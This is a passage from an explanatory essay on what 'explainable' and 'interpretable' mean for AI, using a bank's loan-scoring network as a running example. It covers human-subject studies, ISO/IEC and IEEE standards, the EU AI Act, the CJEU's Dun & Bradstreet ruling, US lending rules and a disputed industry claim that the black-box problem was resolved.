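- In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

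*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no experiments with people. Researchers choose a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, and treat a better value as a sign of a better explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once researchers have validated the measure, for example in experiments with people. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

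Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the claim should match the evaluation. An engineer who has cut a rule list from forty rules to ten can claim that the list is shorter, but must test it with loan officers before claiming that they understand it better.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a human-grounded test of this sort. Participants with at least a high-school education had to calculate a model's output for one input and then for a slightly altered one. The models were decision trees, neural networks and logistic regressions, which are linear models that convert a weighted sum into a probability. The researchers counted correct answers only among participants who were confident, so the measure excludes people who were unsure, the readers a bank should worry about most.

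A forced choice measures little more than plausibility. Simulation tests are better because people have to use what they have understood, and their answers are checked against the model's actual output. But a wrong answer can mean either that the person misunderstood the explanation or that the explanation misdescribes the model. If the bank asks the first applicant what would have to change for the network to accept her, she will say, based on its letter, that she should pay on time. She understood the letter, but her answer is wrong because the network lowered her score for her street. The bank should therefore check separately whether readers can say what an explanation implies and whether that is true of the network. Rewording the letter will help only if readers misunderstood it.

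The checks that follow from the standards can also be sorted into Doshi-Velez and Kim's categories. The standards don't use these categories, so the sorting is inferred from their wording.

| Check | Kind of evaluation | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989: appropriate information is available | None of the three | People could obtain the information |
| IEEE 7001: the manual, guide or "why?" function exists | None of the three | Users could obtain an explanation |
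| TR 24028: continuity, consistency and selectivity | Functionally-grounded | The explanation behaves as it should when inputs or models change |
| TS 6254 draft: behavioural accuracy | Functionally-grounded, if a program applies the explanation | The explanation fits the decisions |
| TS 6254 draft: simulatability | Human-grounded | People can work out the output |
| TS 6254: a given audience comprehends the reasons | Human-grounded or application-grounded, with members of that audience | That audience understands |

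Only the last two rows concern comprehension, and only if an auditor tests people. An auditor could instead look at a ten-rule list and judge that anyone could follow it, but that would only be a guess about what the audience understands. IEEE requires information in a form that is meaningful to its audience, so an assessor has a reason to test people's understanding, but the assessor can check the levels without doing so. Young's hint experiments on reasoning models also did not test whether a reader could follow the reasoning.

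### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simple, visible models help the people who use them. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either could see its weights or were given it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

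In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group without a model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's estimate of the price|

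The clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, as expected. But on ordinary apartments, participants followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predictions unchanged.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was invented to test whether participants would correct a bad prediction. The model greatly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

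In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who had simulated the model well were then attached to its inflated price. In the fourth experiment, 800 people did not have to simulate the model, and half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the model. Without it, people who could see the weights were again worse at this, but with it there was no significant difference.

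The researchers used the same weights to design the trap. They noticed how heavily the model weighted bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. So Rudin's claim that people can find faults in a readable model holds for someone who looks for them deliberately, but a loan officer working through a pile of applications may not notice the same faults.

The experiments tested only laypeople, on one task with one kind of model, and experienced loan officers may do better. Based on these results, the bank could still try flagging unusual applications and having officers form their own view of an application before they see the network's score.

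### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Specialists are the obvious audience for technical explanations, but they misread them too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a data set on people's incomes, a trained model and a tool for interpreting it. Five used SHAP. The other six had a *generalised additive model*, which has the form

prediction = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(working hours) + …

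and is readable by design, because a person can look at a graph of each function. The participants also received a tutorial.

The researchers had planted several common faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the true age of a tenth of the people with high incomes with the average, 38, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names, but ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work on current data.

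A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, partly just because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations until they made no sense, though experienced data scientists were less prone to this. The bank's own engineers could make the same mistake, so a claim that a model is "explainable to engineers" also needs to be tested.

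In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners the same questions about a data set and a model. A control group had no interpretability tool, two groups had fixed charts, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. The groups with fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate.

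The researchers explain this by *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, which a chart supplies quickly. They had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but participants who used them also gave inaccurate answers and reported more effort. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. The results for the interactive tools cast some doubt on IEEE's ranking of an interactive guide above a manual, although IEEE's users are a different audience with different tasks.

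Expertise may affect how people use these tools more than whether they need them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) interviewed and observed 23 expert and novice data scientists, and found that the novices were motivated by curiosity, while the experts wanted efficiency and were more cautious. A company that tests its explanations only on its most senior engineers may therefore get an overly favourable result.

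### The warnings in Annex C

Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 6254, "Concerns and limitations", covers such dangers. The March 2025 draft of the annex lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation as human cognitive biases. The second applicant could fairly be said to over-interpret when he takes −5.5 as a forecast of his score with a clean record. The draft also lists "information overload", which is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain their own results.

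The annex also covers excessive persuasion, including how it interacts with the expertise of different stakeholders. This concern is sensible because an explanation that persuades everyone equally, whether or not the decision was right, doesn't help a loan officer tell good decisions from bad ones, and an applicant with no training would find this hard to notice. People usually fix an unclear explanation by making it simpler and more fluent, which can also make a false explanation more convincing.

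But the annex is marked "informative", which in ISO and IEC documents means that nobody has to follow it to conform. The definition of explainability mentions comprehension but not confident misunderstanding. If a bank measured only how many applicants felt they understood its letters, its successes would include people who had misread the letters without realizing it.

### How often researchers ask anyone

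Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched an academic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, reported a human study.

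The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such work, so the search could have missed papers that used only that phrase. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues mention a count of over 100 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 alone that tested AI outputs and explanations on people making decisions, so 128 in a decade looks low. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested their methods with users. They argue that even if their figure were too low by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested explanations on people. By either count, most papers did not test their explanations on people.

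Many of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't state how many people took part. Others recruited students when the intended users were doctors or pilots, or recruited only two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an alternative with obvious logical flaws.

Researchers who skip such tests often argue that their method is explainable by design, or that a short explanation in plain language is obviously clear. Suh and colleagues reply that even brief texts in a reader's own language can be confusing. Another objection is that a representative group is hard to recruit and that people are biased. Suh and colleagues answer that researchers already use data sets with similar faults to measure accuracy, and compare an untested explanation to a drug sold without clinical trials.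 Requiring such tests is too strict for a paper that presents an early idea, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a formal measure, but it is fair for a bank that sends out thousands of letters.

Suh and colleagues make an exception for scientists who use explanations to discover how something works, because specialists can check the discovery directly. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can reasonably claim the same exception if they say only that specialists understand their results, so they don't need to test a circuit diagram on non-specialists such as loan applicants. But specialists can be wrong about their own understanding, and Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to develop. Olah and colleagues' test, in which people predict the effects of editing a circuit's weights, would therefore be more convincing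 if the person taking it had not drawn the diagram.

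## What regulators ask for when they use these words

A bank that follows a technical standard can largely choose to whom it explains its system, but a law can take away that choice by giving certain people a right to certain information. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this in several places. Its binding articles never define "transparent", "interpret" or "explain", so a reader has to work out the requirements by looking at who must receive the information and what that person must then be able to do.

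The Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it, share these duties. If a software company had sold the bank its loan-scoring network, the company would be the provider and the bank the deployer. A bank that builds its own network is both. Providers and deployers don't have to give the rejected applicant most of the information the Act requires.

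### A description without a duty

Recital 27 comes closest to defining transparency. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They explain its aims and help courts interpret it, but create no duties of their own. In the recital, as quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights.

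Explainability is therefore one part of transparency, as it was in ISO and IEC's TR 24028, but the recital does not define explainability. The last three parts consist only of informing people.

The recital draws on ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The recital's opening, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, describes the group's principles as non-binding. According to *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), the group preferred the word "explicability" and used it in two senses. In the technical sense, a system is explicable if people can understand and trace its decisions. The wider sense also requires that they can understand its purpose and how that relates to the choices behind its design. An account of why the bank wanted a network would count only in the wider sense. It is unclear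 from the recital which sense applies.

### Interpreting a score

Article 13 is the Act's main transparency requirement for high-risk systems. It requires them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, online edition of the Act). Here "interpret" applies to the system's output, which at the bank is a score.

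A loan officer could interpret a score of 4 in two ways. If the manual says that 50 of 200 past applicants with that score failed to repay, she can read it as a risk of about one in four. That reading requires only good records of past results. She may also want to know why this applicant scored 4 when another scored 9, and for that she needs some account of how the network treats an application.

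Both readings fit the article's wording, but the rest of the article favours the first. The provider must supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". They have to cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider whose network has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

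On this reading, a careful manual would be enough, and neither the software company nor the bank would have to know what the network computes. This reading is close to NIST's 2023 sense of interpretability, the meaning of an output for the purpose at hand, but far from Rudin's, because she would want the officer to be able to read the model.

Article 13 can also be read more strictly, because it requires providers to *design* their systems to be sufficiently transparent, as well as to supply instructions. Another recital says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. On this reading, if the network is unreliable for self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, and officers cannot recognise those cases from the score and the manual, the provider might have to add an explanation method, use a simpler model or build in a warning. But an effective warning would let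 officers use the scores properly without revealing anything about how the network calculates them, so even the stricter reading does not require knowledge of the network's internals.

Under Article 14, the provider must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

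This is the closest the Act comes to asking for the methods of explainable-AI research, but the article mentions the tools only as an example and does not require anyone to create them if they are unavailable. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the Act does not explicitly mention explainable AI here.

The word "correctly" sets a higher standard. If the provider supplies SHAP charts and loan officers read the bars as forecasts, as the second applicant did, the officers have a tool but do not interpret the output correctly. Article 14 also requires that overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The data scientists trusted charts they could not describe accurately, which suggests that the two requirements can conflict, because a tool meant to help with interpretation can increase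 reliance. A provider would have to test the charts on loan officers to find out whether they have this effect.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page opens with a summary, labelled as not legally binding, which says that humans must be able to "monitor, interpret, and override the system". The article itself requires them to interpret only the system's *output*. A compliance officer who read only the summary might conclude that someone at the bank must be able to interpret the network.

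### Chatbot notices and model documentation

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, providers of chatbots, AI agents and avatars must design them so that people learn they are interacting with AI. If the bank has a chatbot on its website, a sentence at the start of the conversation would be enough, because "transparency" in Article 50 does not refer to understanding how a system works.

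Providers of generative systems must also mark their outputs in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. A provider could meet this transparency duty for a picture without directly informing anyone, because the mark can be invisible to people.

Article 53 covers *general-purpose* models, such as the large language model behind the bank's chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

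These duties require more detail about the model than Article 13 does because they cover how the developer made it, but they don't cover what it learned. A developer can fully describe a model's training data, method and test results without knowing how the model adds two numbers.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, does not have to supply the first two sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exception makes practical sense because outsiders can test such a model themselves. But it substitutes access to the weights for information that people can read, and a small company using the model might have learned more from the documents.

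### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and in one respect stricter. When a company makes a significant decision about someone purely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

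The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a protected trade secret, but it lost.

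It had told her little of use. It gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract had found the opposite, so the explanation she received was for a different result.

The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, nevertheless thought the firm had done enough. CK challenged the City's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what information the firm had to give her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the firm would also have to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that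 she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning across the EU's official languages. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", while the English and German words can suggest either intelligibility or value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot choose the one that suits it. It then considered the purpose of the right. People need the information to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for the decision.

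It concluded that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

The Court thereby answers both questions on which standards-writers and researchers disagree. The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so the bank could not satisfy the Court by telling the first applicant about missed payments that had not affected her score. The applicant herself must also be able to understand the explanation, so the weights of the bank's network and the equation for each layer would be accurate but of no use to her. Giving the formula would be different for the two-parameter score,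 because the Court objected to a *complex* formula, and "twice your years in the job minus three times your missed payments" is about as concise as an explanation can be.

In CK's case, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The second applicant scored 2 when the cut-off was 8. The bank could tell him that with an average payment record he would have scored 9 and got the loan. He can understand this, and it avoids the mistake that the SHAP chart encouraged. The engineers can check it by changing one entry and running the network again, without knowing anything about its circuits. The Court therefore requires a causal explanation of how inputs affect results, but not a mechanistic one.

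How much the company must say about the *use* of each piece of data is slightly less clear. One passage of the judgment says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A list of the data alone might satisfy the passage in the judgment, but it would hardly satisfy the formal ruling, which refers to the procedure and principles.

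The ruling also limits secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The applicant may still have to rely on someone else to check whether the explanation she received is true, but the authority can at least compare it with the model, which she could not do if all she had was a letter.

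In 2023, Nannini and colleagues complained that the GDPR set no baseline for what kind of explanation was sufficient, and feared that it offered only the illusion of a remedy. The Court has since supplied part of that baseline, but national courts still have to decide what is intelligible in each case.

### What Article 86 adds

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems, and must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The person must also consider that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights.

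In an opinion published shortly before the Act's adoption, AlgoSoc questioned how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. Its main use is probably for decisions that a person helps to make. If a loan officer considers the network's score, looks at the file and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that the decision was not purely automated and so falls outside the GDPR provision. Article 86 could still cover the decision because it was based on the system's output.

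The bank might comply by writing that a computer model scored the application, that the officer gave the score considerable weight, and that the main grounds for refusal were the low score and a short employment history. This describes the *decision*, including the officer's part in it, but explains almost nothing about why the score was low. The article does not specify whether "main elements" include the reasons for the score, and it does not contain the words "actually applied". A court could read the same requirement into "meaningful", as the Court of Justice did with the GDPR, but it would be interpreting a different text.

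*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a demanding reading of that right, in which the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. Consumers would struggle to do that with a letter that attributes a refusal only to a low score.

The summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page is imprecise here too. It describes explanations of decisions "made by high-risk AI systems", whereas the article refers to decisions that the deployer makes based on the systems' output. The summary's wording would seem to leave the loan officer out of the explanation, although her role is one of the reasons for having the article.

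### When the duties begin

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's pages on *Article 13* and *Article 14*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for the systems covered by Annex I. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the site's *Article 53* page.

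The duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, which has issued guidelines on them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that generative systems on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to add the technical marks, and that breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* said the right to an explanation would start on 2 August 2026. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the main requirements for those systems now begin 16 months later. If an automated system refuses an applicant in the meantime, the applicant can more safely rely on the GDPR.

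| Provision | Who receives something | What would probably satisfy it | Start date for the bank's kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer | A manual, and a design that lets loan officers read and use the scores properly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Training, tools and controls with which they interpret scores correctly and can override them | 2 December 2027 |
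| Article 50 | People dealing with AI, and detection software | A notice on the chatbot, and machine-readable marks in generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
| Article 53 | Authorities, companies using the model, and the public | Documentation of the chatbot's underlying model and a summary of its training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | The affected person | A clear account of the score's role and the main grounds for the refusal | 2 August 2026 under the original timetable |

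None of these provisions requires anyone to know what a network computes internally. A provider might investigate this to meet one of them, for instance if officers keep misinterpreting the scores, but compliance depends on the result.

### How scholars read the policy language

Teodorescu and colleagues claim that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They think this creates a liability risk large enough to deter investment, because a company cannot tell what it has to build. They want the law to define each term and set measurable criteria for explanations.

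The claim is too strong for the final text. Article 13 lists information that helps to *explain* an output separately from information that enables deployers to *interpret* it, which suggests the words are not synonyms. The articles also apply the words to different things. Systems must be transparent, deployers interpret outputs, and affected people receive explanations of decisions. Teodorescu and colleagues quote an earlier wording of Article 13, with "users" in place of "deployers", so some of their criticism may fit the draft better. But they are right that the Act leaves a company to infer the differences.

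The paper defines interpretability in two different ways, which shows how difficult the job is. In one part, interpretability is an AI system's capacity to model a cause-and-effect relationship in a way that people readily understand, and simple linear models are fully interpretable in this sense. In another, it is the extent to which subject experts can understand an algorithm's outputs. The bank's network certainly doesn't meet the first definition, but it might meet the second if credit analysts know what its scores mean.

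They argue more convincingly that the Act treats transparency as a tool for protecting rights and encouraging innovation, while explainable-AI research aims more narrowly to reveal properties of an algorithm. A regulator therefore values transparency for what people can do with it, but many researchers want to reveal how the model works for its own sake. This explains why a court can reject an accurate formula that a researcher would welcome, and why a lawyer may accept a sentence that tells a researcher almost nothing. Neither kind of explanation is a failed attempt at the other. An engineer can more usefully ask which design choices would help people exercise their legal rights.

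Nannini and colleagues reviewed a wider set of documents, comparing communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, dating from 2018 onwards, with research on explanations. They excluded passages in which "explanation" meant one person accounting for business conduct to another, as in an audit. This keeps the review focused on AI but omits a sense of the word that lawyers often use.

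Nannini and colleagues found that policies often rest on coarse notions of explanation. Policymakers tended to treat explanations as a way to manage risk and gave little attention to whether the methods were feasible or whether people could use the results. Researchers are partly at fault because they have not agreed on what a valid explanation is. Nannini and colleagues warn that this gap leaves much to the discretion of whoever supplies the explanation, who may meet the wording of a requirement without helping anyone. Their review predates the final AI Act, but Article 13's repeated "where applicable" gives providers that kind of discretion.

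The recipients need not be the people affected, either. Söderlund's *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines what the Act offers oversight bodies. It discusses this as "qualified transparency", which means disclosure to selected bodies with the authority to examine a system. In her doctoral thesis, Söderlund accepts that informing individuals remains relevant but emphasises oversight. That makes sense for the bank, because an applicant sees only one refusal, while an authority could compare thousands and notice the role of the street. Söderlund also analyses AI transparency as a "floating signifier", a term whose meaning shifts with whoever uses it.

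*Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a short piece by the German technology association VDE, introduces Article 13 with a definition of transparency that doesn't match what the article requires. The definition comes from another ISO/IEC document, TR 29119-11, and describes transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A provider who relied on it might give the bank full access to the network and its training data and assume that was enough, but Article 13 would still require that loan officers be able to interpret the scores.

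The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, warns that transparency under the GDPR differs from transparency as EU legislators use the word for AI systems. Under the GDPR, controllers must inform people about the impact of processing their data. The bank needs to comply with both requirements, and a document that satisfies one may be useless for the other.

### A European standard that fills in few of the gaps

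Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's general requirements precise. Following one creates a presumption of compliance only if it is a *harmonised* standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the parts of the law it covers.

Europe already has one standard on transparency, the taxonomy EN ISO/IEC 12792. CEN approved the ISO/IEC text in August 2025, and the European version was published that November. National standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to ISO/IEC, the European bodies did not change the text, so the European version has the same definitions. These come from ISO/IEC 22989 and refer to information for stakeholders, a much wider group than the deployers in Article 13.

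Publication as a European standard does not by itself bring the legal presumption, and EN ISO/IEC 12792 does not appear to have been written for that purpose. Standards that support an EU law usually have an annex matching their clauses to the law's requirements. Its two annexes instead give examples, one of templates and the other of stakeholder roles. Its introduction describes it as a basis for developing other standards, including ones for particular regions.

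It does have a clause on "documenting the internal functioning of the system", which sounds like what researchers want. The clause lists the type of technology, the features extracted from the input, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model and the settings used in training. The bank's engineers could document every item for their network and still not know that it marks down certain streets.

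JTC 21, the European committee, also set out to write a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, whose subject matches Articles 12 to 14 much more closely. Until the Official Journal cites a standard for those articles, a provider has to argue from the Act's wording that its system is "sufficiently transparent".

### Published reports in California, specific reasons from lenders

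American law contains both a very broad use of "transparency" and a strict rule about explanations that manages without any of the three words.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers of the most capable AI models. When they release a new model, they must publish a report with information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report and publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers may leave out of these documents trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published.

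Transparency here means disclosure, as it does for ISO and IEC, but the disclosures are mostly about the company's conduct. A developer could comply fully without knowing how its model reaches an answer. That may be reasonable for the law's purpose, since the public can hold a company to a published promise without understanding how its model works.

The rule for lenders is much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long required more than a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under its official commentary, a lender that relies on a scoring system must give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and must disclose the true reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The basic duty is in the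 statute, so a regulator cannot abolish it by changing its guidance.

The bank's letter about missed payments would break this rule, because missed payments had no effect on the first applicant's score. The bank would have to name her address, but the commentary does not require it to explain how or why the address counted against her. Like the Court of Justice, American lending law requires the stated reason to be the real one, but it requires less explanation. An applicant in Ohio might be told only "residential area", without the intelligible account of the procedure that an applicant in Vienna could expect.

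## What goes wrong when a developer calls a model explainable or interpretable

American lenders must tell refused applicants the true reason for the refusal, but a company describing its own technology to customers or legislators usually has no comparable duty to define "explainable" or "interpretable". Listeners often take these words to mean more than the evidence supports. They may assume that somebody understands a model because its developer has published documents about it or released its weights. They may also assume that an explanation feature gives true explanations, that a few traced circuits amount to an understanding of the whole network, or that the reasoning text a model displays is its actual reasoning.

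### How the black-box problem came to be "resolved"

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI. According to the Press Herald, Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that making AI companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. His firm sent Biden an open letter, which the software engineer McNamara (2023) discussed in *Open Source AI* on 3 November. The signatories included the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta.

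The firm also sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. The inquiry began on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and the deadline for evidence was 5 September. But If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, written by opponents of building superhuman AI, places the firm's evidence after the letter to Biden. If that is right, the evidence arrived after the deadline, though UK Parliament lists hearings as late as 28 November.

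Both texts contain the same short argument. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes because the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent. It then claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensures the integrity of open-source models, but it did not name the advancements. Casado made the same claim to the US Senate.

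The firm's claim might have been defensible if it had used "transparent" as ISO and IEC do, since developers of open models often publish a good deal about them. But the claim referred to the *logic* behind a model's conclusions, which interpretability researchers were trying to find, with limited success. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who later worked on the weight-sparse transformers, considered it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work" in 2024.

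When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the claim wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses the firm of lying, but Carmack's answer suggests that at least one signatory was merely careless. *If Anyone Builds It* says that neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

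Later research suggests how far off the claim was. In May 2024, about six months after the letter, Anthropic announced that its researchers had found millions of features inside Claude Sonnet. *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that this was the first time they had successfully used the technique on a frontier language model. The researchers cautioned that they had found far from all the features, and that finding the rest with the same methods would take more computing power than training the model had. In 2025, less than two years after Washington received the letter, a group of academic researchers told it the opposite in Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, writing that "currently, AI systems are black boxes".

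The firm's conclusion would not have followed even if the premise had been true, because a method for interpreting networks doesn't guarantee the integrity of a particular model until someone has applied it to that model and found nothing wrong.

Critics can be imprecise too. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding engineers had of Deep Blue, a chess program whose builders could state what every number in it meant. The site admits that it did not calculate this figure. Understanding has no agreed unit, so nobody can check either "one-thousandth" or "resolved", though the site's warning is much closer to the evidence.

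Calling a whole system a black box can also give its operator an excuse not to disclose what it knows. Tech Policy Press applies the phrase to the workings of a network's connected neurons, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company does not understand. But the bank knows who raised its cut-off and when, and it can tell an applicant this without interpretability research.

### Weights that anyone can download

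Casado's Senate statement also contains a more common mistake. Casado compared open source to peer review, with "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" examining each line for flaws. This is a reasonable description of ordinary software, where a reviewer could find a line that subtracted points for certain streets.

In a neural network, no single line of code would contain a penalty for a street. The penalty would be spread over the weights, and however many people read them, they would not find out what any weight was for. Reviewing the software that loads a model can reveal security flaws, but not what the model has learned.

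In TS 6254's terms, a model whose weights have been released is no longer a closed box, but it is still opaque. IBM's *What is black box AI?* similarly distinguishes models whose developers deliberately hide how they work, often to protect intellectual property, from models that become black boxes as a by-product of training.

Open weights let outsiders start to study an opaque model. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argued that academics cannot afford to build such models themselves and could contribute little without open ones. This is a good argument for open weights, and interpretability research supports it. Nanda and his colleagues could test Anthropic's findings on Qwen because its weights were public. The argument is stronger if the black-box problem has not been resolved, because that leaves academics more to study.

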